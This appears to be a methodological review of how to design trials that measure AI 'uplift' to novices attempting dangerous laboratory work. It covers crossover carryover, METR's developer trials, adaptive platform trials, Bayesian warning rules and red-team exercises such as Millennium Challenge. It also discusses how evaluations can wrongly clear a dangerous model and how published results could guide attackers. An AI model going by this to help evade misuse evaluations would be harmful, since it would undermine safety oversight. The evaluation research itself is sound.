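- **AI supplies missing knowledge.** Novices then gain most, because experts already have it. In the one set of tests where Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI, they had given both groups the key research paper. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, though a mistake in the instructions makes the result less reliable. Researchers could test this explanation by giving reference material to a random half of each group and checking whether it shrinks the effect of AI.
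- **Users need knowledge to spot bad advice.** People with some training then gain most. The Kenyan trial fits this explanation, as do the Active Site participants who followed wrong advice on molecular cloning. Researchers could have specialists grade the advice each participant received, then check whether people who knew more were better at rejecting the mistakes.
- **Scores hit a ceiling.** An expert who already gets 95% can't gain more than five points, even if AI helps a great deal. Harder tasks, or a record of how long people take, would reveal the hidden benefit.

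In an early-2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. A ceiling effect doesn't explain this result, because it can hide a gain but can't produce a loss. The explanations can also be true at the same time. For example, if complete beginners can't spot bad advice and experts have little left to learn, people in the middle will gain the most.

### Ratios and differences

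Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 17%, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, and raises trained people's from 50% to 70%. The second pair of figures is invented. Which group appears to gain more again depends on the measure:

| Measure | Novices (5% to 17%) | Trained people (50% to 70%) | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 3.4 | 1.4 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 2.3 | Novices |
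| Difference in success rates | 12 points | 20 points | Trained people |
| Fall in failure rate | 13% | 40% | Trained people |

All four calculations are correct. To count extra successes, a developer multiplies the difference in success rates by the number of people who would try. With 1,000 novices and 100 trained people, AI would add 120 successes among the novices and 20 among the trained people. Novices would account for more of the extra successes whenever they outnumbered trained people by more than five to three.

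If AI helps novices and harms experts, so that Cronbach's lines cross, changing the measure can't reverse the interaction, because every measure in the table will show a gain for novices and a loss for experts. When both groups gain, which group gains more can depend on the measure, so a claim that one gains more means little until the researchers name the measure they used.

### From novices to trained attackers

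A developer that has tested only novices might assume that some measure of the effect is the same for trained people. Suppose assistance raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 17%, and trained people succeed 50% of the time without it. Adding the same difference would bring trained people to 62%, and applying the same odds ratio would bring them to about 80%. Applying the same ratio of success rates would bring them to 170%, which is impossible. The developer can't tell from the novice data which assumption is right.

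A simple model shows how trained people could gain more even if AI teaches them less. Suppose success requires both a workable plan and good hands-on technique, and that the chances of the two multiply. These numbers are also invented:

| | Chance of a workable plan, without and with AI | Chance of good technique | Overall success, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 25% and 75% | 10% | 2.5% and 7.5% |
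| Trained person | 70% and 90% | 80% | 56% and 72% |
| Novice planner with trained helper | 25% and 75% | 80% | 20% and 60% |

AI improves the novice's planning far more than the trained person's, but the novice loses most of that improvement through poor technique. The novice gains 5 percentage points overall, compared with 16 for the trained person.

The largest gain, 40 points, goes to a novice who plans with AI and has someone else do the practical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site and Zhang trials, calls this arrangement relatively unexplored and suggests that trained staff or an automated laboratory could carry out the plan. Such an attacker would still have to persuade or deceive someone into helping. Trials in which everyone works alone don't measure this risk.

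Active Site's trial provides little evidence about trained people because it included so few of them. Hong and colleagues scored biology experience on a 30-point scale, and 84% of participants had 10 points or fewer.

A better trial would recruit people at every level of experience and randomize AI access within each level, with the same tasks and time limits for everyone. Researchers would have to choose tasks that some novices can complete and many experts can't. They would also need to repeat the trial as models improve, because the largest gains could shift from trained people to novices as wrong advice becomes rarer and the ability to spot it matters less.

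## Crossover designs and the carryover of knowledge

People differ so much in knowledge and ability that a small trial can easily end up with more capable people in one group. A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each person with themselves. In the simplest version, researchers randomly choose half the participants to work with AI in the first period and with only the internet in the second. The other half work in the opposite order. Each condition comes first for half the participants, so if practice improves everyone's scores by the same amount, the improvement cancels out when researchers compare the two conditions.

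### How many people a crossover saves

Suppose N people take part, their scores have a variance of σ² in both conditions, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. In a parallel trial, where each person works in only one condition, the groups have N/2 people each, so the estimated effect has a variance of 4σ²/N. In a crossover, each person contributes the difference between their two scores, which has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over N people gives 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. Dividing this by the parallel trial's variance gives:

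(1 − ρ)/2

If the correlation between each person's two scores is 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many people as a parallel trial. Even with no correlation, it needs half as many, because everyone provides two scores.

A parallel trial like Active Site's would have needed about 880 people for 90% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If the correlation between each person's outcomes in the two periods were 0.5, a crossover would need about 220, though each would spend 16 weeks in the laboratory instead of eight. The reduction would probably be smaller, since outcomes that few people achieve tend to correlate weakly. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) calculated roughly this correlation for 30 outcomes from published social science experiments. The median was 0.27, at which a crossover needs a little over a third as many people as a parallel trial.

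### How carryover biases the estimate

Carryover is the effect of an earlier condition on performance in a later one. Let m be the average score without AI, τ the true effect of AI, c_A the carryover from working with AI, and c_I the carryover from working with the internet. The table also gives an example in which m is 40, τ is 20, c_A is 10 and c_I is 2.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
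| AI first | m + τ = 60 | m + c_A = 50 |
| Internet first | m = 40 | m + τ + c_I = 62 |

In the first period, people with AI score 20 points more than people without it, which is the true effect. In the second, they score only 12 points more, because the people now working without AI still benefit from what they learned with it. The usual crossover estimate is the average of the two differences:

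½[τ + (τ + c_I − c_A)] = τ − (c_A − c_I)/2

In the example, this is 20 − (10 − 2)/2 = 16 points. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because the confidence interval narrows around 16 instead of 20. Carryover doesn't bias the estimate if it is the same from both conditions, but there is little reason to expect that. If AI leaves people less able to work alone, as it did in the Turkish school trial, a crossover overstates the effect instead.

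Some statisticians think the danger of carryover is exaggerated. In *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, Willan and Pater (1986) calculated how much carryover would make a parallel trial preferable and concluded that this much was unlikely in many situations. According to Willan's *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, a crossover has more statistical power than a parallel trial if the carryover, as a share of the treatment effect, is below 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the limit is 1, so the crossover would still have more power in the example, where the 8-point difference in carryover is 40% of the effect.

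But that argument applies to detecting an effect, not to measuring its size. If a developer decided that any gain under 18 points was harmless, a large enough crossover study would lead it to wrongly clear a model whose true effect was 20 points.

### Why statisticians abandoned the two-stage test

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed that researchers first test whether the two carryovers differed. If the test found no significant difference, they would analyse both periods. Otherwise they would analyse only the first, which carryover can't affect. This became standard practice and remained so until Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that it gives misleading results.

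The carryover test has low power because it compares people's total scores across both periods, which leaves in the differences between people that a crossover is meant to remove. If the trial in the example had 100 participants, a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.5, the test would detect the 8-point difference in carryover only about 15% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 920 participants, whereas a parallel trial would need only about 50 for the same chance of detecting the 20-point effect of AI. Liu and Zhang conclude that a study large enough for a trustworthy carryover test usually doesn't need a crossover.

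The procedure also produces too many false positives, even when there is no carryover. Penn State's *Disadvantages*, a page of course notes, attributes this partly to a strong correlation between the carryover test and the first-period comparison. A first-period difference that is unusually large by chance makes the carryover test more likely to be significant. When the test is significant, researchers discard the second period and rely on the misleading first one.

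Liu and Zhang simulated the procedure using figures from a survey experiment on support for welfare spending. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time when there was no carryover difference, but only 43% of the time when the difference was 0.19 points on a three-point scale. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complained that researchers were still using the procedure.

Liu and Zhang recommend asking how large the carryover difference would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 11 to 21 points. It would include zero only if people carried over at least 22 points more from the internet than from AI, so the finding that AI helps is safe. In misuse research the upper end matters more. If experts thought people might carry over as much as 12 points more from AI than from the internet, the researchers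 should add half of that, 6 points, to the upper end and report that the effect could be as large as 27 points.

### Why waiting doesn't remove knowledge

Drug researchers usually leave a gap between the two periods, called a washout, so the first drug can leave the body. After five half-lives, only about 3% of it remains. Patients with a chronic disease then often return to roughly their earlier condition, which makes the second period a fair test. Crossovers don't suit treatments that cure, because a cured patient has nothing left to treat. Teaching someone to do a task raises a similar problem, because they can carry what they learned into the second period.

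People forget slowly and unevenly, and they usually relearn material faster than they first learned it. Someone who has solved a particular problem may remember the answer for months. A long washout would also give participants time to study or use AI on their own, and give the developer time to replace the model.

Participants can also carry over skill in prompting. In a simple crossover they have little chance to use it, because nobody has AI twice. The problem is greater when people alternate several times, as ten of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did, because their later AI sessions may reflect the ability of practised users rather than beginners.

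### Alternatives to the simple crossover

The safest alternative is a parallel trial with a baseline test. Everyone first takes a test without AI. The researchers then randomize participants to groups and adjust the final scores for the baseline scores. Participants may learn something from the baseline test, but they learn it before they are split into groups. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the baseline and final scores.

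Researchers can also have everyone work without AI first and then with it. Nothing learned from AI can then affect the control scores, but the effect of AI is mixed with the effect of practice. If practice adds 10 points and AI adds 20, the researchers will see a gain of 30. To separate the two, they need a randomized group that continues without AI in the second period, which turns the study into a parallel trial with a baseline test.

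| Design | Variance at ρ = 0.5 | Variance at ρ = 0.8 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups | 1 | 1 | Needs the most people |
| Parallel groups with a baseline test | 0.75 | 0.36 | Needs a baseline test that predicts final scores |
| Crossover | 0.25 | 0.10 | Unequal carryover |
| Control condition first, for everyone | 0.25 | 0.10 | Can't separate AI from practice |

The variances are relative to a plain parallel trial with the same number of people. If the baseline test were the laboratory task itself, nearly all novices would fail it, so it would reduce the variance only slightly. Researchers would need to measure something that varies among novices and predicts later success, such as reasoning or manual skill.

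In a crossover, researchers can also use two matched sets of tasks, so that nobody sees the same problem twice. This prevents people from reusing remembered answers, but they can still apply general knowledge from the first set to the second. Researchers should randomize which set each person does with AI, in case one is harder.

Researchers can also randomize tasks instead of people. Each participant does many different tasks, using AI on a randomly chosen subset. Like a crossover, this design removes most of the effect of differences between people, and no single early period affects everything that follows. It works best when one task teaches little that helps with the next.

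### METR's trial of experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), METR used this design with 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to a condition. Because the tasks were already defined, the programmers couldn't change them to suit the condition.

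The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. Including the forecast adjusts for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder, and the raw average times differed by 34%. After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

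The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Like the students in the Turkish trial, they were too optimistic about what AI had done for them.

Carryover probably had little influence on this result, because the developers already knew their projects well and did each task only once. Leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks made little difference, which suggests that the developers weren't slow simply because they were still learning the tools. But Becker and colleagues note that unaided skills may fade as people use AI more. AI would then look better only because performance in the control condition had got worse.

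The developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh, AI would look worse than it was. The researchers heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out. A future trial could randomize the order too.

### When people decline to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks.

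| Developers | Work began | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16 | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

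Randomization can't correct for tasks that developers don't submit to the trial. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70% of a developer's tasks and 60% on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developer submits only the first kind of task, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon their hardest tasks only when AI is forbidden, the tasks they finish without AI will be easier than the ones they finish with it, and AI will look less useful than it is.

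METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate how much AI sped up these developers. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly withheld tasks of that kind, the trial missed some of the largest savings.

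Dropout among people denied AI may be less of a problem with novices. Active Site lost 12 people from its control group and 13 from its AI group, so being denied AI didn't seem to make people leave in mid-2025. That could change as more people get used to working with AI.

### Choosing a design in late 2026

Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to choose what to randomize based on how one condition can affect another. Researchers should randomize people if participants carry knowledge from one task to the next, and whole teams if colleagues share knowledge. A study that trains novices in laboratory work for weeks should therefore use parallel groups, preferably with a baseline test. Randomizing tasks suits experienced people who have many separate tasks, if they are willing to do some of them without AI.

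Crossovers will remain attractive because uplift studies are small. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 participants in the studies they discussed with practitioners. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a parallel trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 13 points. A crossover of the same size could detect an effect of about 7 points with the same probability, if the correlation between each participant's two scores is 0.5. But if carryover differed by 10 points between the two orders of conditions, the crossover's estimate would shift by 5 points.

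METR is also trying methods that don't ask anyone to give up AI, but these have weaknesses too. Respondents to one of its surveys (METR, 2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been before, gave lower figures than any other group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long 5,305 coding sessions by seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats these estimates as a rough upper bound.

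*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) instead compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output rose less, partly because colleagues took longer to review code that AI agents helped produce. Misuse researchers have no comparable records of attackers' work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot that avoids both carryover and the need for a group without AI. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task and, like the comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, measures only the difference between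 two models.

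## Adaptive platform trials for a succession of AI models

METR's pilot compared two models, but developers release several a year, so a trial that starts from scratch for each one will often be out of date by the time its results are available. Medical researchers can test a succession of treatments without starting again by running a platform trial, in which treatments enter and leave over time under one protocol and share a control group.

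### How a platform trial runs

The organizers first write a master protocol, which sets the rules for all the treatments, such as who can take part, what the control group gets and how researchers measure the outcome. To add a treatment, they write a supplement and use the same sites, staff and randomization system. FDA's draft guidance *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (June 2026) warns that such trials take longer to set up and need more coordination.

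An independent committee examines the results at planned points, called interim analyses, and keeps those results from the researchers. It follows rules for dropping a treatment that is harmful or unlikely to succeed, and for stopping early if one clearly works. The rules must be strict because each extra look is another chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive.

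British hospitals used this design in the RECOVERY trial of treatments for Covid-19. They enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020 and more than 11,000 by mid-June. A computer assigned each patient to usual care or one of several drugs, with usual care twice as likely as any single drug. On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 assigned to usual care. The trial had already stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine, which showed no benefit (27.0% died, compared with 25.0% on usual care).

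Dexamethasone then became part of usual care, which changed the treatment that control groups received. In RECOVERY's later test of the drug tocilizumab, 82% of patients were already on steroids. 31% of patients died with tocilizumab and 35% without it, a difference that mostly reflects the effect of adding tocilizumab to a steroid.

### Response-adaptive randomization

Unlike RECOVERY, I-SPY 2 uses response-adaptive randomization, which means that a patient's chance of getting a drug depends on how well the drug has done so far. This American breast cancer trial, which began in 2010, sorts patients by tumour type and assigns more of them to the drugs that have done best against that type. A drug "graduates" when a statistical model gives it at least an 85% chance of succeeding in a later trial of 300 patients. The organizers drop a drug if that chance falls below 10% for every group of patients,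 and they test each drug on at most about 120 people.

One combination, veliparib with carboplatin, graduated after 72 patients had received it and been compared with 44 controls. Among women with triple-negative cancer, a hard-to-treat type, it cleared the tumour in an estimated 51%, compared with 26% of controls. But a later trial of 634 patients, BrighTNess, also tested carboplatin without veliparib. The tumour disappeared in 53% of women given both drugs, 58% of those given carboplatin without veliparib and 31% of those given neither. Carboplatin had apparently produced the whole benefit. Researchers running an uplift platform could make the same mistake if they introduced a new model together with better training and then attributed the gain to the model.

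Adaptive randomization also needs quick results. I-SPY 2 gets them by using the tumour's disappearance as its endpoint, a surrogate that Buyse and colleagues found almost useless for predicting a drug's effect on relapse. Active Site couldn't have adapted, because it randomized all 153 people in a single batch and nobody was left to assign when the results came in. A platform would have to admit people in stages.

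Changing the chances of assignment during a trial can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose AI makes no difference, but 10% of people succeed in the first half of a trial and 20% in the second because later recruits are better prepared. If the organizers assign 50 people to each group in the first half, then 80 to the AI group and 20 to the control group in the second, the combined success rate will be 16.2% with AI and 12.9% without it. The FDA recommends comparing people within each period or weighting them by their chance of assignment.

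Fixed randomization is probably better than adaptive randomization for misuse research. Doctors like adaptive randomization partly because more patients get the better drug, but participants in a harmless laboratory task get no such benefit.

### What a shared control group saves

Testing three models in separate trials, with 75 people per group, takes 3 × 150 = 450 participants. Testing them in one trial with a shared control group takes 4 × 75 = 300.

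Making the control group larger than the others saves a few more, because every comparison uses it. If a share p of N participants is in the control group and the rest are split equally among k models, the variance of each comparison is proportional to:

k / (N(1 − p)) + 1 / (Np)

The FDA shows that, for a fixed number of participants, comparisons between each of k models and a shared control group are most precise when the control group contains a fraction p = 1/(1 + √k) of them. This makes the control group √k times as large as each model's group. With three models, about 103 controls and 59 people per model give the same precision as 75 people in every group, but require 280 participants instead of 300. RECOVERY's two-to-one ratio is the best for four drugs.

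The figures in the second column are based on 440 people per group, roughly the number Active Site would have needed to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success.

| Design for three models | At 75 per group | At 440 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trials | 450 | 2,640 |
| Shared control group of equal size | 300 | 1,760 |
| Larger shared control group | 280 | 1,640 |

The drawback of sharing a control group is that if its members happen to be unusually able, every model can look harmless. Suppose three models have equally large effects, and each comparison has a 90% chance of detecting its model's effect. Three separate trials would all miss the effects about 1 time in 1,000. With a shared control group of equal size, all three comparisons would miss them about 16 times in 1,000. A larger control group reduces this risk.

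FDA generally doesn't ask for a stricter significance threshold when several different drugs share a control group, since separate trials wouldn't need one.

### Controls from an earlier period

These savings require all three models to be in the trial at the same time. If the models arrive six months apart and each leaves before the next enters, each needs its own 75 controls and the total is 450 again, unless researchers reuse earlier control participants. Statisticians call these earlier participants non-concurrent controls because they joined before anyone could get the new treatment.

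Reusing earlier controls is risky when conditions change. Suppose 7% of people with only the internet succeed in January and 12% in July, because videos and websites have improved. If 20% succeed with a model released in July, its true effect is 8 points, but a comparison with the January controls gives 13. Reusing controls can also make a new model look safer than it is, if the most motivated people volunteer first and the early controls do unusually well.

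FDA therefore recommends that the main comparison use only control participants who could have been assigned to the treatment being tested. It allows exceptions in rare circumstances, such as when a disease has too few patients. Researchers should then decide before the trial starts to use older control data, adjust for changes over time, and check whether the result holds without the older data.

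The simplest adjustment is a regression that gives each treatment one effect and each period another. It estimates the change between periods from groups present in both, and assumes that this change is the same for everyone. That assumption is doubtful for AI. As people get better at prompting, success should rise in the groups that have AI, but not in a group without it. This invented example shows what could happen if the organizers stopped recruiting controls in the second period:

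| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 15%, but not measured |
| Older model | 20% | 30% |
| Newer model | Not yet released | 35% |

The older model's group improved by 10 points, so the regression assumes that the control group also improved by 10 points, to 20%. It then estimates the newer model's effect as 35 − 20 = 15 points, when the true effect is 20.

Bayesian methods offer another way to use old data. They start from a prior, a description of what researchers believed beforehand, and update it with the new results. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, gives the rule for a success rate. If the prior is Beta(a₀, b₀) and y of n new participants succeed, the updated distribution is:

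Beta(a₀ + y, b₀ + n − y)

The sum a₀ + b₀ is the number of people the old evidence counts as. Active Site's control group had 5 successes and 71 failures. If 6 of 40 people in a new control group succeeded (15%), counting the old group in full would give an estimated success rate of 11/116, or 9.5%. Counting each old participant as a quarter of a person would give 7.25/59, or 12.3%.

Some methods choose the discount automatically, borrowing less when the old and new results disagree. They would work poorly here because the difference between 5 out of 76 and 6 out of 40 could easily be due to chance.

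FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, covers borrowing data from earlier trials. According to Ji, FDA expects researchers to justify the borrowing in advance, guard against a conflict between old and new data, and test the design under a range of assumptions, usually by simulation. For uplift studies, those simulations should include a scenario in which only the groups with AI improve over time.

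### Fixed versions and whatever is available

In Active Site's trial, the treatment changed as Hong and colleagues gave the AI group each new model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI when it came out. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, in time for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in time for the last 5. Everyone in the AI group switched at the same time, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair, but the trial can't show whether either model helped, because by August participants also had weeks of practice.

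A change of model during the study would cause more trouble in a platform that admits people in stages. Someone who joined in June would have GPT-5 only for the end of the course, while someone who joined in August would have it throughout. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the treatment is a fixed model version or whichever version is available at the time.

Testing a fixed version of a model suits a developer deciding about that model, and it lets researchers compare models and repeat a study. Letting participants use whatever models are available suits a government that wants to know what novices can do with AI this year, since an attacker can switch to a better model. However, the resulting estimate goes out of date faster and can't show which model is responsible for a change in results.

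When a new model comes out, the organizers of a platform trial could randomly give it to half of the current AI group and keep the other half on the old one. New recruits could enter either group or the control group. The current participants would show the benefit of switching partway through, and the new recruits would show the effect of having the new model from the start.

### Keeping the comparison stable

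The control condition can also drift as more websites build in AI. Active Site blocked the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and later trials would have to block more AI features. If researchers stop blocking them, the control group will have some access to AI, and the measured effect of a new model may shrink even if the model is no less dangerous.

Organizers of a medical platform trial would face a similar choice if a drug in the trial became standard treatment. FDA advises them to consult the agency before changing the control group, because the change can affect the purpose of the comparison, the sample size and the use of earlier data.

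Comparing each model only with its predecessor would be worse. If every new model added 3 percentage points, no single comparison would look alarming, but five releases would raise success from 7% to 22%. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

An uplift platform should keep a group with no AI in every round, even as working without AI becomes artificial, and add a group with the AI tools people ordinarily use. Comparisons with the first group measure the total effect of AI over the years, while comparisons with the second show what a new model adds to what people already have.

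### METR's proposal for regular trials

Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, which is too little time for a long trial. A post for METR by one of the people who ran Active Site's trial therefore proposes in-depth trials about every six months, and more often later, with several models tested together. Companies would still run benchmarks on every model, and the trials would check whether those benchmarks predict what people can do. If decision makers needed constant evidence, a "continuous" trial could keep recruiting people as new models came out.

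The plan assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. If misuse is unlikely, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable until the next trial. METR acknowledges that the plan doesn't work for models that a developer can't withdraw, or when the possible harm is too great or the wait too long.

METR considers the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's trial comparable to that of two leading biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. This comparison slightly favors trials, because a benchmark can test the next model for almost nothing, while a trial needs new participants. METR replies that most benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models beat them. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share. METR thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, is a bigger obstacle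 than money.

### Recruitment, time and old models

RECOVERY was fast because its patients were already in hospital and their outcome was measured after only 28 days. An uplift platform has to recruit healthy volunteers who are free for weeks. It also needs new volunteers for every round, because people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices. In drug trials, the FDA allows patients to return for another drug after a gap long enough for the first to wear off.

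Laboratory space is another limit. Active Site handled 153 people in eight weeks. At that rate, testing three models with the 1,640 people in the table would take 11 rounds, or about 20 months without a break, and by then the models would be old. Detecting only a large effect would take two rounds, because a platform would need about 225 people for three models and a shared control group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 25%. A platform of realistic size could therefore detect a large effect within months, but it couldn't establish that a model has only a small effect.

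A standing platform can save the months that researchers spend on ethics approval, recruitment and pilot tests, though it can't shorten an eight-week task. If a developer gave the platform early access to a model, researchers could also start the task before the model's release.

Researchers may lose access to the models they need for comparison. One team that Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that a model had changed and the earlier version was no longer available. The interviewees suggested that developers guarantee fixed, labelled versions for the length of a study, if necessary through a secure research service. A platform trial would need access to these versions for years. It could also include a model with downloadable weights in every round, because the organizers can keep their own copy. That model would give researchers a stable comparison, although people's skill in using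 it would still change.

### Interim rules when the feared result is a large effect

Medical platform trials drop drugs that look unpromising. An uplift platform that dropped AI models in the same way could clear a dangerous one by mistake. Suppose a model doubles novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and the organizers drop any model whose users are not ahead of the control group when each group has 38 people. They would drop this model about 22% of the time. If they drop a model to make room for a newer one, they should record its result as inconclusive.

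Bayesian rules can separate a warning from a reassurance. Ji describes a criterion for drug trials that has the form:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the effect, a is the smallest effect that matters, and c is the required certainty. An uplift platform could warn a developer once there was an 80% probability that its model raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose 9 of 30 people succeeded with the model and 2 of 30 without it. If every success rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the probability would be about 89%, which is enough for a warning but far from proof.

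To declare a model safe, the organizers should require much more certainty that its effect is below a limit considered harmless. On the same assumption about prior beliefs, Active Site's primary result gives about a 93% probability that AI less than doubled success. That would satisfy a developer that required 90% but not one that required 95%, so the organizers have to set the required probability before they see any data.

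The monitoring committee also has to decide who should learn of its findings. In medicine, a large benefit is a reason to publish quickly so that patients can get the drug, but publishing a large uplift would show attackers which model to use. The committee should therefore first warn the developer in confidence and give it time to strengthen its safeguards. Publishing one model's results can also reveal information about another. The FDA warns that if a trial publishes one drug's results, anyone who knows the combined figures for the control group and a second drug may be able to work out how the second is doing. Developers that share a platform are competitors, so the committee should keep those combined figures from all of them until the trial ends.

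## Free-play and scripted adversaries in security exercises

Unlike people in a platform trial, who all follow the organizers' protocol, an attacker makes their own plan. Organizers of military and security exercises have long had to decide how much of this freedom to give the team that plays the enemy.

In a scripted exercise, the opposing team carries out a plan that the organizers wrote. This suits rehearsal because the defenders get to practise the intended procedures. It also makes results comparable, since units that face the same attack differ mainly in how they respond. In free play, the opposing team chooses its own actions. Organizers use it to find weaknesses they hadn't thought of and so could not have scripted.

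An uplift study resembles a scripted exercise when researchers set everyone the same task, as Active Site did. Red teaming, in which people look for any way to get dangerous help from a model, is closer to free play. Paskov and colleagues note that red teaming often lacks the controls needed to estimate AI's effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study, similarly argues that red teaming can prove that a model has a dangerous capability but can't by itself establish that the model helps non-experts in general.

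### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military ran a $250 million exercise called Millennium Challenge. Myers (2002) reports in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that it had 13,500 participants at 25 locations and combined real troops with 42 linked computer simulations. The exercise was set in 2007 and tested a concept called rapid decisive operations, in which American forces (Blue) would use better information and coordination to defeat an enemy (Red) quickly.

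Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) explains that he expected Blue to intercept electronic messages, so he sent the most sensitive orders by courier and his control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Blue then moved warships into the Gulf and gave Red an ultimatum with a deadline. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first from the air and sea and with missiles. According to the National Security Archive (2024), he defeated the simulated naval group in ten minutes, partly with attacks from commercial ships.

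A retired naval officer who reviewed the missile hits counted major warships and four amphibious ships among Blue's losses. The exercise's control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper says the group reached its ruling by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

The organizers also limited what Red could do:

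- Red could not start significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue had too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. The organizers changed the night rules twice in the first days.
- From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Some of these orders switched off air defences near the route of a planned landing.
- The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons, although they were in its arsenal.
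- When Blue couldn't gather enough force to attack four islands, the control group told Red to surrender two of them.
- Blue couldn't find Red's commander, so the organizers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August.

Van Riper argued that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win, so its later successes were little evidence of whether the concept worked. Nextgov (2002) reported that he stepped down as Red's commander midway through the exercise.

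General William Kernan, who headed the command that ran the exercise, defended it in a press conference transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Millennium Challenge was an experiment with new concepts and had to cover certain events in the time available. Real transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, and a simulated chemical attack would have left real troops waiting for the ground to clear. He denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, but accepted that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid if one judged the event as an exercise. He also regretted promising "free play".

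Kernan thought the simulation had exaggerated the naval defeat. The real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the virtual fleet to match, though the navy would normally fight from beyond the horizon. The organizers had also turned off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at commercial traffic. Van Riper's report answers part of this criticism. The naval officer recounted the losses without the missiles Red had launched from the air, which a modelling fault had made impossible to shoot down, and found only one fewer ship lost. But the recount doesn't show what would have happened to a fleet farther from shore.

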